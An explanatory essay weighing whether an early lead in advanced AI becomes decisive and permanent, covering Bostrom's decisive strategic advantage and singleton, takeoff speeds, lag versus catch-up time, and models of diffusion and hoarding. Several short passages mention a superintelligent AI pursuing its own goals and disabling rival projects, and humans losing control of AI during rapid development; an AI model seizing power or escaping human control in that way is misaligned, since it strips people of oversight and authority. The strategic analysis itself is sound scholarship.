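# Does a first-mover lead in AI become decisive and lasting?

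## What the claim says and what it needs to be true

Several companies and governments are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Many people want them to hurry because they expect whoever succeeds first to gain an advantage that rivals can never undo. In American politics, people who make this forecast are usually concerned with China, and they conclude that democracies must build advanced AI before the Chinese government does.

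Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a strong version of the claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world is at stake. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was more guarded. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He argued that if China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI. He said it was unclear whether that would last, but raised the possibility that, because AI can help to make smarter AI, their "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

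Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, contains an even milder version of the claim. The company argues that tighter rules on chips and copying might let the United States and its allies "lock in a 12-24 month lead", which would be enormously advantageous. But it expects an ongoing contest and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line.

These claims differ because a follower can overtake the leader in a contest without a finish line, and a two-year lead is not permanent. Only the strong form supports the conclusion that a country should accept almost any sacrifice to be first, and that is the form that circulates in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it through newspaper ads, industry white papers and congressional hearings, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says "the single greatest risk of AI" is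 that China wins global dominance.

Whether an American victory would be better than a Chinese one is a separate question. Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* distinguishes four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is still the best option once rivals react. The case for racing needs all four, and the first itself combines more than one claim.

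### Three links

The forecast consists of three statements, and it holds only if all of them do:

- The first to arrive stays ahead.
- Being ahead gives power over rivals.
- Rivals cannot later undo that power.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much the same sequence from the writings of people who hold the view, which it calls the dominance doctrine. In this version, AI that automates AI research turns a small lead into one that nobody can close. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defenses that outclass everyone else's. Finally, it stops all other AI programs by threat or attack, making its position permanent.

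Each link can fail while the others hold. A country could have the best AI for decades and still be unable to dictate anything to a rival with nuclear weapons. It could also gain power over that rival and lose it two years later, when the rival's AI catches up. The second link can also fail in a less obvious way. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7* that AI may become more capable than the rest of humanity combined without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties across society control the copies.

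### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The standard term, *decisive strategic advantage*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Mateusz quotes the book, an actor has this advantage when its technological and other superiority is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz argues that being "merely much more powerful" is not enough, citing Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but did not get the political outcomes it wanted. The gap between the United States and China today is far smaller than in those wars, so nearly all of the advantage would have to come from AI.

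Bostrom's second, older term is *singleton*. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would both qualify. He suggests that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allow it to suppress every internal challenge.

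The two terms correspond to different links. Decisive strategic advantage is the strongest form of the second link, the ability to dominate. The term doesn't specify how long that ability lasts, so an actor could have it for a year, choose not to use it, and lose it. A singleton results if an actor uses the advantage successfully, and its possible permanence is the third link.

Bostrom separates having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, thinks this definition is too loose to test. He proposes that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own, while it continues to develop its own. By this definition, a weapon that kills 99% of humanity might be decisive for a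 terrorist group but worthless to a democracy, which would never use it. The stricter definition suits the democratic-lead argument better because that argument is about states with voters and allies.

Bostrom's question also differs from the current one in who would hold the lead. He asked whether a single AI project could come to dictate the world's future. The argument about China concerns a coalition of states that already has a large share of the world's wealth and arms and contains several competing AI companies. The coalition could stay ahead of China for years while none of its companies stays ahead of the others. Evidence about leads between companies is therefore only indirect evidence about leads between countries.

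### Multiplying the links

Three statements that each sound plausible can add up to something improbable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives the first link a probability of 0.7, the second 0.5 and the third 0.4. If the three are independent of one another, the probability that all of them hold is

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14

or about one in seven.

But the three numbers shouldn't be treated as independent, because very fast AI progress would raise all of them. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, a faster takeoff (the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it) produces a wider gap between the leading project and the next. A wider gap makes it more likely that the leader can overwhelm a rival's defenses, and a rival with only weeks to respond has little chance of reversing the result. Pimpale writes that if the climb takes hours to weeks, the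 first actor to start may reach technologies that were otherwise decades away before anyone else has begun. If it takes months to years, which he considers the better guess for systems built like today's, several projects may be climbing at once, with none far ahead.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that the links have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 if progress is fast and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 if it is slow. The averages are still 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, but the whole chain has a probability of about 0.50 in the fast case and 0.01 in the slow one. That makes 0.26 overall, nearly double the first answer, and almost all of it comes from the fast case. Two people can therefore agree on the average probability of every link and still reach quite different conclusions if they disagree about how far the links rise and fall together.

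The links also interact more directly, because an actor with a decisive lead could, as Bostrom noted, use its superiority to prevent others from catching up. If it does, the lead has to last only until the leader has acted. A follower that would have closed the gap in three years is too late if the leader acts in two.

### Models, weights and chips

Testing the first link requires a few industry terms. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its *weights* are the numbers that make up the trained model, often trillions of them, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer cannot recall it afterwards, and users can remove any built-in safeguards.

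*Compute* is the computing power, in practice mostly advanced chips, that developers use to train and run models and to test new research ideas. American and allied companies design and make the most capable chips. *Export controls* are the American and allied rules that limit sales to China of those chips and the equipment for making them. The United States introduced the first round of its current chip controls in 2022.

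*Diffusion* is the spread of a leader's knowledge and methods to others by any route, from published papers to espionage. One route is *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers so that it gains part of the other's ability.

### Lag and catch-up time

When people say that China is some number of months behind, they may mean either of two quantities. The *lag* is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The *catch-up time* is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stopped improving. The lag can be measured, with some error, from what has already happened, but the catch-up time has to be forecast.

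A case from the summer of 2026 shows how the lag and the catch-up time can differ. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, an open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), gives it a preliminary score of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organization Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. American models had passed that level between February and March, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The strongest American model in the comparison was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected partners on April 7 and which scaling01 estimated at 161. If Chinese models continued on their trend, they would reach 161 in early March 2027. Scaling01 counts from the release of Mythos Preview, which gives eleven months. The catch-up time as defined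 above starts at the release of Kimi-K3 and is a little under eight months.

So the same scores gave a lag of about five months and a catch-up time of almost eight. These figures are uncertain because they come from one blogger, who had to convert the Mythos Preview score from Anthropic's own version of the index, and his 90% band for the crossing runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The catch-up time is about five and a half months at the early end of that band, nearly the same as the lag, and eleven months at the late end.

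The distinction between lag and catch-up time does not depend on his estimates. In an invented example, the *capability gap*, the difference between leader and follower on a capability scale, is 6 points. The leader has been gaining 18 points a year and the follower 9. The lag is 4 months, because the leader was at the follower's present level 4 months ago. The catch-up time is 8 months, because the follower will need that long to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal when both sides improve at the same steady pace. If the leader releases a much stronger model tomorrow, the catch-up time jumps but the lag stays the same, because the date on which the leader passed the follower's level is already fixed.

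How much a six-month lead matters depends on how much AI improves in six months. One common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. scaling01 writes that in software engineering this length doubles about every four months. At that pace, a leader six months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. If the length doubled only once a year, the tasks would be 1.4 times as long, and if it doubled every month, 64 times. Aschenbrenner has this last, very fast kind of progress in mind when he writes, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He makes the claim conditional on a rapid *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating.

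Whether a lead is decisive also depends on how long the leader needs to turn a better model into something useful against a rival. Anthropic argues that a government could start using a new ability to find software vulnerabilities within weeks, in which case a six-month lead is ample. A weapon that requires physical experiments, new factories and retrained armed forces may take years, and rivals could close a six-month gap in the underlying AI before the first such weapon works.

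### Three views

One view is that a small lead grows until it is decisive, because the leader's AI takes over AI research first and each improvement speeds up the next. Bostrom makes this argument in his case for a lone frontrunner, as does Aschenbrenner in his essay. A second view is that leads shrink because followers learn from leaders. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a guest section to Grace's summary, observes that new technologies usually diffuse, and an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, calls AI knowledge "leaky". A third view, which Amodei and Anthropic defend, is that a lead lasts only if the leader keeps advanced chips from its rivals, because followers can copy ideas but not compute.

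The views overlap. Anthropic says Chinese models have stayed close because of distillation and loopholes in the export controls, which concedes much to those who expect leads to shrink. It also expects an advantage in compute to compound into better algorithms as AI does more of the research, which is close to the argument that a lead grows. The three camps disagree about which of these forces is strongest.

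Parts of the dispute can therefore be tested. If small leads grow, the gap between the best American and Chinese models should widen as AI does more of the research. If followers learn quickly, the gap should stay small or narrow. If the lead depends mainly on chips, the gap should track each side's chip supply. The camps disagree about how much ability a follower can gain through distillation, theft, leaks and open release, or by rediscovering the same ideas alone. They also disagree about whether automated AI research would multiply a lead or run short of compute, and whether earlier technological leads are any guide. The second link raises the question of whether a country with much better AI could coerce or disarm a nuclear-armed rival, which no measurement of AI models can settle.

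## The view that a small lead grows until it is decisive

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom bases his case for a lone frontrunner on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the usual time gap between rival projects pursuing the same technology. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap, the leading project finishes its takeoff before the next project starts its own.

To estimate the gap between leader and follower, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century. The follower arrived 49 months later with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles, and 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. He calls these figures very approximate and concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. All six gaps were longer than two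 weeks and shorter than ten years, so one project would almost certainly go through a two-week takeoff alone, while several would go through a ten-year takeoff at the same time. The record is split for a one-year takeoff, with three gaps longer than a year and three shorter.

People who reject Bostrom's conclusion often reject the speed of AI progress it assumes. Grace noted in 2014 that many of them did not believe a single AI project could become more capable than the rest of the world in less than a month.

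Bostrom argues that a small lead may be enough even in the middle case, because the climb can speed up after what he calls the crossover, the point at which the AI begins to do most of the work of improving itself. He compares competing projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the one in front passes the top and starts down the other side. Suppose the climb to superintelligence takes a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more after it, and the follower starts six months after the leader. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, but the follower doesn't reach its crossover until month 15. During those three months the follower's AI still depends mainly on human researchers, and Bostrom thinks the leader could use that time to disable the other project.

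### A fixed lag and an exploding gap

The follower in that example stayed six months behind throughout. When capability doubles at a steady pace, a constant lag keeps the ratio between leader and follower the same. If capability doubles every four months, a leader who is six months ahead will be 2.8 times as capable as the follower both this year and next.

According to Amadori and colleagues, proponents of the dominance doctrine expect "exponentially compounding progress", under which any gap could only grow. If both sides follow the same exponential curve, one behind the other, the difference between them grows, but their ratio and the time lag stay constant. For the ratio to grow as well, growth has to be faster than exponential.

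A simple curve of that kind is the hyperbola

C = 1/(T − t)

where C is capability, t is the date in months and T is a fixed date in the future. Capability follows this curve if its growth rate is proportional to capability itself, for instance because the AI does the research and a better AI does it faster. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into the time before T. A follower six months behind has the capability that the leader had six months ago, which is 1/(T − t + 6). Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives

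ratio = 1 + 6/(T − t)

The table applies this formula, with units chosen so that the leader's capability is 1 a year before T.

| Time left before T | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 month | 12 | 1.7 | 7 |
| 3 days | 120 | 2.0 | 61 |

The leader improves 120-fold between the first and last rows and the follower only threefold, even though the follower is never more than six months behind.

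Bostrom drew a similar curve to illustrate an intelligence explosion. In his example, the AI's capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. On that curve, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as a rival six months behind at the crossover, and nearly 8 times as capable one month before the end.

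The result depends mainly on growth having this shape. Nobody yet knows whether AI research will accelerate itself in this way, and no real process reaches infinity. Bostrom himself expects such a curve to flatten as the system approaches physical limits. Once it does, the follower begins to catch up. If the leader stops improving three days before T, the follower catches up fully six months later. After five of those months, the leader's level would still be eleven times the follower's. The leader would therefore have a long period of great superiority, but it would have to use it before the six months ran out.

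The example also assumes that the follower takes as long to reach each stage as the leader did. The follower could move faster by copying the leader, but would move slower if it could not get enough chips.

Finally, a 61-fold lead is meaningful only for a quantity with a natural zero, such as the length of the tasks a side's AI can handle or the number of automated researchers it has at work. The ECI has no natural zero, so ratios of ECI scores are meaningless. We can infer little about military power even from a true ratio in research ability, because military power also depends on factories, soldiers and geography.

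The same arithmetic makes this view hard to test in advance. The ratio rises only from 1.25 to 1.5 between 24 and 12 months before T, a change that someone comparing two models on a handful of benchmarks could easily miss. A lag that has been steady for years is therefore only weak evidence against the view. It isn't evidence for the view either, because ordinary exponential growth also produces a steady lag.

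### Why the leader might pull away and shut the door

Bostrom concedes that imitation works against a leader. But he argues that a follower may fall so far behind that it can no longer absorb the leader's advances, perhaps because the leader has moved to a new kind of system and improvements to the new system do not work on the old one. A project that is far enough ahead may also be able to stop leaks or sabotage its competitors.

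He thinks an AI frontrunner would have another advantage over a human organization because it could expand without taking on disgruntled staff. Companies and governments become harder to run as they grow, partly because their employees have interests of their own and some will sell secrets or leave for a rival.

Grace and a reader of her summary questioned parts of this. Grace observed that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from outside the system, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace until then. The reader asked why a rival with access to the leader's code would need months to change course when it could just run the code. Another reader answered that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might be written for different hardware.

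A lead that opens up in this way is still temporary unless the leader stops the others. Bostrom gives several reasons why people in that position might hold back. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a small chance of gaining much more. People follow moral rules, and they hesitate before irreversible acts with unforeseeable results. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. Conquest is also expensive. Bostrom thinks the United States, the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, would have faced almost unthinkable costs if it had used its monopoly to conquer the world.

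Bostrom expects these restraints to be weaker for a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals. It could be a single agent with no internal factions, and it might accept gambles that no government would. This part of his argument does not apply to a race between the United States and China, in which the winner is supposed to be a government that controls its AI. A democratic government would still be restrained by voters, allies and rival agencies. His remaining point applies to governments too, because greater superiority lets anyone dominate with less effort and bloodshed. If a country could disarm all others at the press of a button without killing anyone, it would be far more tempted than the United States was in 1945.

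### A gradual takeoff with a leader who hoards

So far the argument has required a takeoff that is short or accelerates sharply. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that a lead could become decisive without such a takeoff. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's prediction that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, with many competitors advancing together. He still put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

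He first estimates how large a technological lead would have been decisive in the past. In chess's Elo system, a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time, and he imagines rating states' ability to wage war the same way. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have outrated the entire world of 30 years earlier by 400 points or more. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was decisive at the old pace, then a 3-year lead is decisive when progress is 10 times faster, and a lead of just under four months is decisive when it is 100 times faster.

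The historical claim is the weakest part of the argument. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and one reader objected that the German army of 1939, if it had fought in 1910, would have run out of fuel and munitions because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied it.

Kokotajlo argues that a project can get three years ahead even if the rest of the world combined is innovating faster. In his model, each project produces innovations at its own rate and chooses whether to publish them or keep them secret. Every project can use the public innovations plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret innovations is ahead, even if it produces only a small part of the total. Its lead over the runner-up grows as long as it adds secret innovations faster than the runner-up does, and grows more quickly still if innovations speed up research.

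Whether a project can hoard its technology for long enough depends on how much leaks and whether the project can keep raising money. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and funding problems don't become 10 to 100 times worse when research becomes 10 to 100 times faster, because people still do the spying and investors will still fund companies that lose money for years. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still got its bomb four years after the United States. He thinks a single AI project would leak far less than a whole economy such as Britain's, which failed to keep its early industrial technology at home.

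In the scenario he considers typical, the leading project starts a year ahead, and spying, sales and leaks halve its lead. He equates the remaining six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years. By his standard of 30 years, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

With numbers put in, the model also gives a smaller lead than Kokotajlo needs. Suppose one project produces 5% of all innovations and keeps them secret for five years, while everyone else publishes everything. The others would then need about three more months to match its stock of innovations. That lead is close to what Kokotajlo requires if innovation runs at 100 times the old pace, but far short of the three years he requires at 10 times. To be three years ahead after five years of secrecy, the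 project would have to produce nearly 40% of the world's innovations. These figures don't include any increase in research speed from the innovations themselves, which would help the leader. Kokotajlo promised an improved version of the post but never wrote it, and later said he had found a big mistake in the original argument.

### Coalitions against the leader

The main objection to Kokotajlo's argument was that the other projects could band together, sharing their discoveries with each other but not with the leader. He recognized that trade already has a similar effect, since a country that refuses to sell its technology earns less and so has less to spend on innovation.

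He replied that a research coalition would be harder to form than a trade bloc, because AI progress depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face, whereas an economy depends on millions of separate decisions. In the discussion that followed, he added that a coalition would have to keep its own work secret from the leader, which is difficult for a large group because many people could leak it. He also said that a coalition that succeeded would be another project with a decisive advantage.

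Kokotajlo's critics expected progress to depend more on computing power, energy and data than on rare individuals. They argued that a company that sells nothing cannot pay for those for long. If AI is making the economy grow very fast, investors who could fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor the next. Kokotajlo accepted that this was a problem for a private company, but suggested that a government could tax the growing economy and spend the money on a secret project. Another reader pointed out that a company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

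This exchange matters more for races between companies than for races between countries. The critic who pressed the point about money agreed that a major power could gain a technological lead over the others and then easily win a war, and that faster progress would shorten the time this takes. The United States and its allies have the tax base that Kokotajlo's lone project lacks, but they also have many more people who could leak secrets.

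### Gulf War arithmetic

In a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also equates a short lead during fast progress with a long one at the normal pace, and he uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the effect of a long lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but Aschenbrenner estimates that its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

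He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A one-year lead would then be worth more than ten years at the usual pace, and a lead of two or three years would match the one in the Gulf War. He thinks even one year might be enough, though that would require progress 20 to 30 times as fast as normal.

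His claim that a lead of months could be decisive relies on a different mechanism from the argument from the Gulf War, so someone can accept that argument and still reject this claim. A few months is too short to design and build a new generation of weapons. The claim instead assumes an intelligence explosion so fast that one side has vastly superhuman AI while the other's is still roughly human-level. The leader then uses its AI immediately, for example to shut down the other side's forces by hacking.

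Aschenbrenner also expects the lead to widen through industry. Once robots can do physical work and build more robots, he thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after ten years. That would give the leader far more weapons as well as better ones. The calculation assumes that the follower has no robots for the whole decade.

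He does not think the American lead is safe, because he believes China could steal the key algorithms, or the weights of an automated AI researcher, and start its own intelligence explosion. He also wants the leader to be able to give up part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months to make sure its systems are under control. A country with a two-month lead could not pause that long without losing it.

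He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is certain, to make the advantage last. In the passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, China would accept limits on the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. On this account, the lasting advantage would come from an agreement between governments as well as from a lead in AI.

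### Strategic monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military superiority that AI might give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear even those weapons and could decide what happened to its rivals. This second condition is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

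The three authors (an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI) see "intelligence recursion", in which AI improves AI, as a path to such a monopoly, and suggest that it could pack a decade of progress into a year. Their reasoning resembles Aschenbrenner's. They argue that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so its sole owner might overwhelm rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. But they advise governments against seeking a monopoly, because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to one.

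Companies have also made this forecast about themselves. An Anthropic pitch deck, first reported by TechCrunch and quoted by Amadori and colleagues, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". No company had pulled that far ahead by July 2026, and scaling01 estimates that Kimi-K3 lags by only about five months. This does not refute the prediction, because the later cycles have barely begun. Anthropic's more recent paper on China is far more cautious.

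### Growing leads in a simulation

RAND, an American policy research organization, observes that both sides of this debate rely on competing intuitions and have no shared way to tell a temporary first-mover gain from a self-reinforcing advantage. It calls the second a *decisive economic advantage*, a state of competition in which the leader's economic gap over a follower keeps widening, making the follower less and less able to contest it.

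The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* explores this view with a computer model of a leader and a follower. In 82 of 4,000 simulated contests, or about 2%, the leader achieved permanent economic dominance by accumulation alone, without an intelligence explosion. In those cases, it nearly always did so by building up a hardware advantage, and hardly ever just because developing AI made it better at developing more.

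Leaders that became dominant by accumulation took a median of 14.5 years. Those that did so through an intelligence explosion took a median of about 10 years, though some took only three. These results depend on the growth rates and other numbers that the author put into the model, so the 2% is not a forecast. But even the fastest of these contests lasted years, while Bostrom's fast takeoff would be over in weeks. The author concludes that the follower has time to respond but warns that this time runs out fast, partly because a follower may not react until the gap shows in its income.

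## The view that leads shrink because followers learn from leaders

A small lead grows only if one project keeps improving its AI faster than its rivals improve theirs. People who expect leads to shrink think this is unlikely. In their view, AI advances through many small steps that several projects take at about the same time, which makes it hard for any one of them to get far ahead. They add that a follower can improve faster than its own research would allow, because it learns from the leader.

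### Many small steps

The economist Robin Hanson has long criticized the idea of what he calls a "local" intelligence explosion. In this scenario, a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big innovation in AI software, applies it to its own system and races ahead. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints this description from Hanson's book.

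That scenario requires innovation to come in large lumps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that it rarely does. Research on innovation finds that most of it consists of many small advances, with an occasional larger one, and citation counts suggest that academic progress is not lumpy in any field. If AI ability is also the sum of thousands of small improvements, a team could get far ahead of everyone else only by making a large share of them itself.

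Some of Hanson's other predictions now look wrong. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading and that Paul Christiano has since taken over as the main defender of gradual progress. Hanson's errors are about when and how human-level AI will arrive, so they don't refute his point about lumps. But his evidence comes mostly from innovations that people published or sold, so it may be a poor guide to a laboratory that keeps its discoveries secret.

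Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) depends less on history. He expects someone to build slightly worse AI before anyone builds the extremely capable kind, because it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, making economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better system would. The better system would therefore arrive in a world that already has something close to it.

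This shows that the steps are likely to be small, but not that different projects will take them. A single project could take many small steps in a row and keep them secret, as the hoarding project in Kokotajlo's model does. Kokotajlo concedes that nobody managed this during the Industrial Revolution, when at least a few nations were always at the leading edge and kept one another in check. To conclude that the same will happen with AI, one also has to show that knowledge moves quickly from leaders to followers.

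### The Durable Lead Assumption

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that leads in AI shrink because followers learn from leaders. He opposes the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. That idea depends on what he calls the Durable Lead Assumption, the belief that a temporary burst of speed can become a lasting gap that rivals cannot quickly erase.

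In Abiri's account, those who think a lead might last give three reasons. The best models need data centers that cost billions of dollars, which few competitors can afford. Export controls keep advanced chips from China. And customers who have built one company's AI into their software find it expensive to switch. Switching costs might protect a company's sales for years, but they would do little to protect one country from another that uses its own models.

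Abiri counters with figures from Stanford's AI Index for 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, and on a test of competition mathematics it fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. The gaps shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China over this period and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

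These figures make the convergence look more complete than it was. When the best models approach the maximum score on a test, the gap between their scores has to close, even if one model is still much better at harder tasks. The Arena's ratings, like ECI scores, have no natural zero, so a lead of 9.3% or 1.7% has no clear meaning, although the fall does suggest that Chinese models were catching up. But Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that China's top models still lag by several months or more, and scaling01 estimated a lag of about five months for July 2026.

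Abiri describes several ways knowledge and ability spread. Nearly two-thirds of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) released in 2023 were open-source, up from 44% a year earlier. Researchers change employers often, and 47% of top researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Secrecy agreements may stop researchers from passing on specific documents, but not from using the skills and general insights they gained.

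Abiri gives the most weight to falling costs. Training a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 two years later. The price of running a model of fixed quality fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model after a training run that reportedly cost $6 million, compared with about $100 million for American competitors, though he notes that the full development cost was probably much higher.

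Falling training costs explain why no capability stays exclusive for long, but not why a gap would narrow, because the leader can use the same savings to train something better. If costs fall by 70% a year for everyone, the follower can soon afford to train a model as good as the leader's old one, but by then the leader has a new one. Of the mechanisms Abiri describes, only those that carry knowledge from the leader to the follower help the follower more.

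### Pushing ahead and catching up

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. For much of the paper, they accept that AGI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but they doubt that a lead of one step would be enough.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that no single step in AI capability is enough for one actor to dominate all others. If capability levels were numbered, an actor at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They find this more plausible than the view advocates of racing seem to hold, that reaching a certain level gives an actor power over everyone below it, even a rival just one level behind. On their account, a decisive advantage would require a substantial lead, which is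 hard to build if catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for thinking that catching up is easier than leading. First, extra computing power and data seem to bring diminishing returns. If every tenfold increase in compute buys the same improvement, for example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is only one improvement behind. Second, a follower can learn from a model that already exists, while the leader has nobody to learn from. The follower can distill the leader's model, or steal its weights and reach the same level at once, provided it has the skill to run and improve what it stole. They also expect a state that is falling badly behind to consider sabotage.

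They say none of this is conclusive. AI might help developers secure their weights, and better algorithms might let a leader escape the diminishing returns, especially if each generation of AI finds better algorithms for the next.

Their response to a possible intelligence explosion is a weaker defense of diffusion. They argue that such rapid development would make humans more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage, but they do not argue that followers would keep up. Someone who expects the leader to keep control can therefore accept their account of how followers normally catch up and still expect an intelligence explosion to produce a decisive lead.

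They also use invented payoffs to work out what their doubts imply for the decision to race. In the version that favors racing, a country gets 4 if it races while its rival holds back and 3 if both hold back. Because a decisive advantage may not be attainable, they reduce the 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But with these numbers, racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better, 1 to 0, if the rival races. So their case against racing also depends on their claim that restraint by one country makes the other less likely to race.

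### The gap as an equation

These arguments leave open how far a follower can get by learning. The economist Li Gan (2026) quantifies this with a model in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan built the model to find how long a country could pause its AI development before a rival overtook it, but it also covers a leader that does not pause.

In its simplest form, the model has four quantities:

- G is the capability gap between leader and follower.
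- v is the leader's speed, in units of capability per month.
- a is the speed the follower would have from its own research alone.
- d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

The follower gains a from its own work and d × G from the leader, so its total speed is a + dG. The gap grows by whatever the leader adds and shrinks by whatever the follower adds:

monthly change in G = v − a − dG

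Suppose we measure capability in months of the leader's progress, so the leader's speed, v, is 1 unit a month. The follower is 6 units behind. Each month, its own research adds about 0.2 units, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap, adding another 0.8. The follower therefore also moves at 1 unit a month, and the gap stays at 6.

If something widened the gap to 10 units, diffusion would supply 1.33 units a month, the follower would move at 1.53, and the gap would narrow. If the gap were only 2 units, diffusion would supply just 0.27, and the gap would widen. From either side it returns to the level at which the monthly change is zero:

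settled gap = (v − a)/d

In this model, learning from the leader limits the lead but does not eliminate it. The lead shrinks if it is larger than the gap at which it settles, and grows if it is smaller.

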